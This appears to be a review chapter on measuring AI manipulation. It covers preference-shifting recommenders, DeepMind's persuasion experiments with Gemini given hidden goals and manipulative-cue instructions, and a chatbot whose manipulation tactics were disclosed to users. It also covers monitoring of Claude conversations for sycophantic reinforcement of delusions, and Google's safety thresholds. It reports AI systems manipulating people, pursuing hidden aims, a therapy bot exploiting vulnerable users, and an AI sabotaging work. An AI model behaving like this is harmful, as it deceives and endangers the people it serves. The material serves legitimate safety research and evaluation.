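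One method represents a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as another list $x$, so that the item's value to the user is $u_t^\top x$. The user sees a set of items and picks one, and the chance of picking an item grows exponentially with its value. The company can record which items the user saw and picked but not the user's preferences, so a neural network estimates the next preferences from this history. Training adjusts the network until its estimates make the user's actual picks likely.

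To test a new recommender, the program estimates a user's current preferences, lets the recommender offer a selection and simulates the user's pick. It then adds this step to the history and repeats the process many times to forecast how the user's preferences would change.

The forecast doesn't settle whether the movement is bad. Carroll and colleagues compare it with a "safe" course that preferences might have taken instead, $u^{\text{safe}}$:

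$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picked with the recommender in place. The difference is large when users enjoy items they would not have valued had their preferences followed the safe course. In one safe course, users keep their initial preferences. In the other, they have the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preferences. The penalised recommender learns to maximise the sum of the items' values under current, initial and natural preferences.

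The test used simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient to like. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to move users towards them. The table gives the total value of the items users picked over a simulated session.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
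| Plans one step ahead | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but by the end it was showing people content they would not have wanted earlier. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores use the users' true preferences. When the researchers instead estimated the scores with the model fitted to records, they ranked the two reinforcement learning systems correctly but greatly underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one. They estimated its value under natural preferences at about 2, when the true value was −1.1. A developer could have used the model to choose between the two systems, but not to judge whether the worse one was acceptable.

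Nobody can check the preferences estimated for real users, but a developer can check predictions of what they pick. In the simulation, a wrong assumption about how people choose made those predictions worse.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as natural change. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how someone's preferences would develop if they could take in everything available, with full control over the process. Nobody can collect that data, so they use random recommendations instead. But a random feed reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If three quarters of a site's videos are angry political commentary, the "natural" user will spend most of their time watching it. Using the person's initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem, but it treats every change as suspect, including a new taste for jazz. Carroll and colleagues add the measures together because they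 don't fully trust any one of them. They present a large departure as a reason to investigate, though it may turn out to be harmless.

### Testing with simulated users

Once a system exists, a developer can have it talk to language models that play users. This is cheap, and it allows tests that would be unethical with volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro talk to simulated users with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to persuasion. A second model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

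In simulated conversations, Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 64.5% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal but no such instruction, and 1.9% when its task was to help the user reach a decision. With real people, the first two rates were 30.3% and 8.8%. The simulation ranked these two conditions correctly but produced rates more than twice as high, so developers should be wary of using simulated conversations to set an absolute limit.

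Tests of propensity can also check whether a model will agree to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on clearly harmful ones. In a later test, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse.

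A simulated user changing its mind is much weaker evidence of influence than a real person doing so. The wildfire program DiPS ranked last when tested on simulated residents but first when tested on people. Simulated users that cannot change can be useful as a control, like the scripted kitchen partner that always fetched onions. The choice of users also matters. The standard benchmarks missed the therapy chatbot's targeted harm because they included no users vulnerable to it.

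### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro. Everyone rated their view again and had the chance to act on it.

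The AI always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy. In one condition, it had instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive people or make things up. The cards also favoured one side.

The tasks differed by domain:

- **Public policy.** Participants considered a real policy question. They could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
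- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus in their chosen mix.
- **Health.** They chose between two supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

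People who began on the AI's side or at the midpoint counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards one end of the scale. People who began on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. The study reports the results as *odds ratios*. In the policy experiments, 232 people switched and 276 did not when the AI had only a goal, which gives odds of 0.84. With the cards, 174 switched and 379 did not, which gives odds of 0.46. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean no difference.

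The table combines data from the three countries. Odds ratios relative to the cards are in brackets, and † marks those whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% (1.39†) | 56% (1.46†) |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% (1.83†) | 49% (2.10†) |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% (1.25†) | 40% (1.34†) |
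| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% (3.53†) | 49% (4.76†) |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% (3.05†) | 65% (3.44†) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38†) | 62% (1.52†) |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% (0.73†) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42†) |
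| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The AI changed what people said more than what they did. Its largest effect on a belief was 32 percentage points, and its largest effect on an action was 10 points. That action was investing the bonus in whatever mix the participant had settled on, so it shows confidence in the plan but not necessarily a move towards the fund the AI favoured.

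In health, the AI given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other domains. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the AI stick closely to its instructions.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A developer that tested only in the US and UK would have missed these differences.

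### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

In the policy experiments, the AI used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but the instruction made no significant difference to how many people strengthened their view, switched sides, signed or donated. In finance, the instruction led more people to strengthen their view, and in health it led more people to switch sides.

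One likely reason is that the cues have different effects. Participants' beliefs were less likely to change in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change when the AI disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Adding up all eight cues therefore combines tactics that may help with tactics that may backfire. But these are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. The AI may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

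The arguments themselves may have produced most of the effect. Both versions of the AI argued for one side and adapted to what the participant wrote. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the more persuasive systems made more factual claims.

The measure of propensity is also rough. The model that searched for cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of those difficult cases, experts' agreement with the model scored 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below chance. Errors like these would make any real link between cues and results look weaker.

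### What the comparison with cards leaves open

A conversation with the AI responds to participants' questions, probably contains more information than six cards, and may hold people's attention longer. Any of these differences could explain the AI's lead over the cards. In finance, the conversation may have helped people understand the funds, which would be influence but not manipulation. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy."

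The most useful additional group would have talked to an AI that helped them decide without favouring a side. The researchers tested such an AI only with simulated users. Another group could have talked to an AI that openly stated its goal and used only honest arguments. Comparing that group with the one that talked to the manipulative AI would have come closer to isolating the effect of manipulation.

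The cards also varied in strength. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, and 58% of those who read them strengthened their view, compared with 17% for the finance cards, which looked like analysts' opinions. This makes it hard to compare the AI's influence across domains. When the AI was told to manipulate, 59% of people in the health experiments strengthened their view, an odds ratio of 1.04 relative to the cards. If the health cards had been as weak as the finance cards, the odds ratio would have been about 7.

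### Showing people the tactics

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same chatbot but varied what people knew about it. The 488 participants, all in the US, asked it for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden aim that would harm them, such as steering them towards high-risk decisions.

About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic and an explanation of what hidden incentive it might serve.

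Without these disclosures, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. With them, the shift was 3.3 points, 78% less. The difference was half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a change to an interface. People who saw the disclosures also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased. Both groups' confidence in their beliefs rose by about the same amount.

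This chatbot's influence apparently depended on people not knowing what it was doing. But people may discount any advice that comes with a warning, including good advice. Ruling this out would require showing some participants similar warnings about an honest adviser. Another group could see only the general notice, to test whether the explanations have any further effect.

The interface also had access to the tactic the chatbot planned before writing each reply, which a real interface would lack. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text of 100 replies, their automatic classifier agreed with human annotators at close to chance level, and the two annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction therefore suggests what disclosure might achieve with a near-perfect detector.

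Even with the disclosures, 40.5% of people's messages simply carried on the conversation, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. Most people who resisted argued with the advice or asked for something more specific or balanced.

### Monitoring real conversations

Controlled studies are too small and too short to find rare harms. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

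Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude rarely invented falsehoods. More often, it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. The user then built on the agreement and asked for more.

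The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Software made up about 40% of use, so an overall average would understate the risk in personal conversations.

Evidence that the harm had happened was rarer. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message Claude had written. The true figures are probably higher, because people who act on a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it what happened.

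The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test because the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with a rating of "severe".

The main limitation of monitoring is that it has no comparison group. A man who tells Claude that his family is spying on him may have believed it for years, and researchers can't tell from the conversation what he would have believed without Claude's encouragement. Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. New Claude models appeared at about that time, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss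 personal problems. A company could separate these explanations by giving a new model to a random share of users and comparing how often such cases occur among them and among other users.

### How far laboratory results carry over

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, reviews this evidence and concludes that AI can measurably change people's beliefs in experiments and is often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. In one study it lists, an AI trying to sabotage people's work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points, though only 108 people took part. In another, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later.

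Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or effective in ordinary life. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns run with their products found little sign that people shared the content widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory because getting a message to people often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose by being wrong, and they hear competing views.

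These reasons apply better to propaganda than to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has already given it their attention, and may not hear another view before acting. A count of flagged posts would also not include their conversation. The low figure for social media is therefore weak evidence about the kind of influence Sharma and colleagues looked for.

Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence for every proposed remedy. Labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and frequent AI users are deceived as easily as anyone else. The disclosures in Smith and colleagues' study may have worked better because they named the tactic and the motive. Bengio and colleagues also warn that measures against manipulation will probably make AI less useful for teaching and emotional support, since those involve influencing people too.

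### Turning results into thresholds

Some developers have written rules for what to do when a model becomes too manipulative. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation, meaning the minimum ability a model would need to pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the four main risk areas in the company's framework. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the level exploratory, and says it bases its tests for harmful manipulation on evaluations like those in the March study.

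The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how a test result leads to a decision:

1. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each critical level.
2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets low enough to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Expert judgement and other information can also count towards the threshold.
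3. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google studies the risk and draws up a response. This usually means adding safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, Google may raise the alert threshold instead.
4. If a model reaches the critical level, Google can still release it once it judges the remaining risk acceptable. One consideration is whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public.

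The odds ratios in the March study depend heavily on the cards used. If an alert threshold were based on those ratios, switching to weaker cards could trigger an alert even if the model hadn't changed. Using the same cards for every model would help, as would reporting the raw percentages.

The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, with a person deliberately using the model to manipulate others. But Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned from vulnerable users' ratings to exploit them, without anyone deliberately using it to do so. The April version added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for less severe risks, but this tier does not yet include manipulation.

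Assessments can also miss increases in persuasiveness when an existing model is updated. Google repeats the full assessment only if a new version has meaningfully greater capabilities, which it judges partly from the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its early warning tests. But later training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger, as Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of two versions of GPT-4o suggests.
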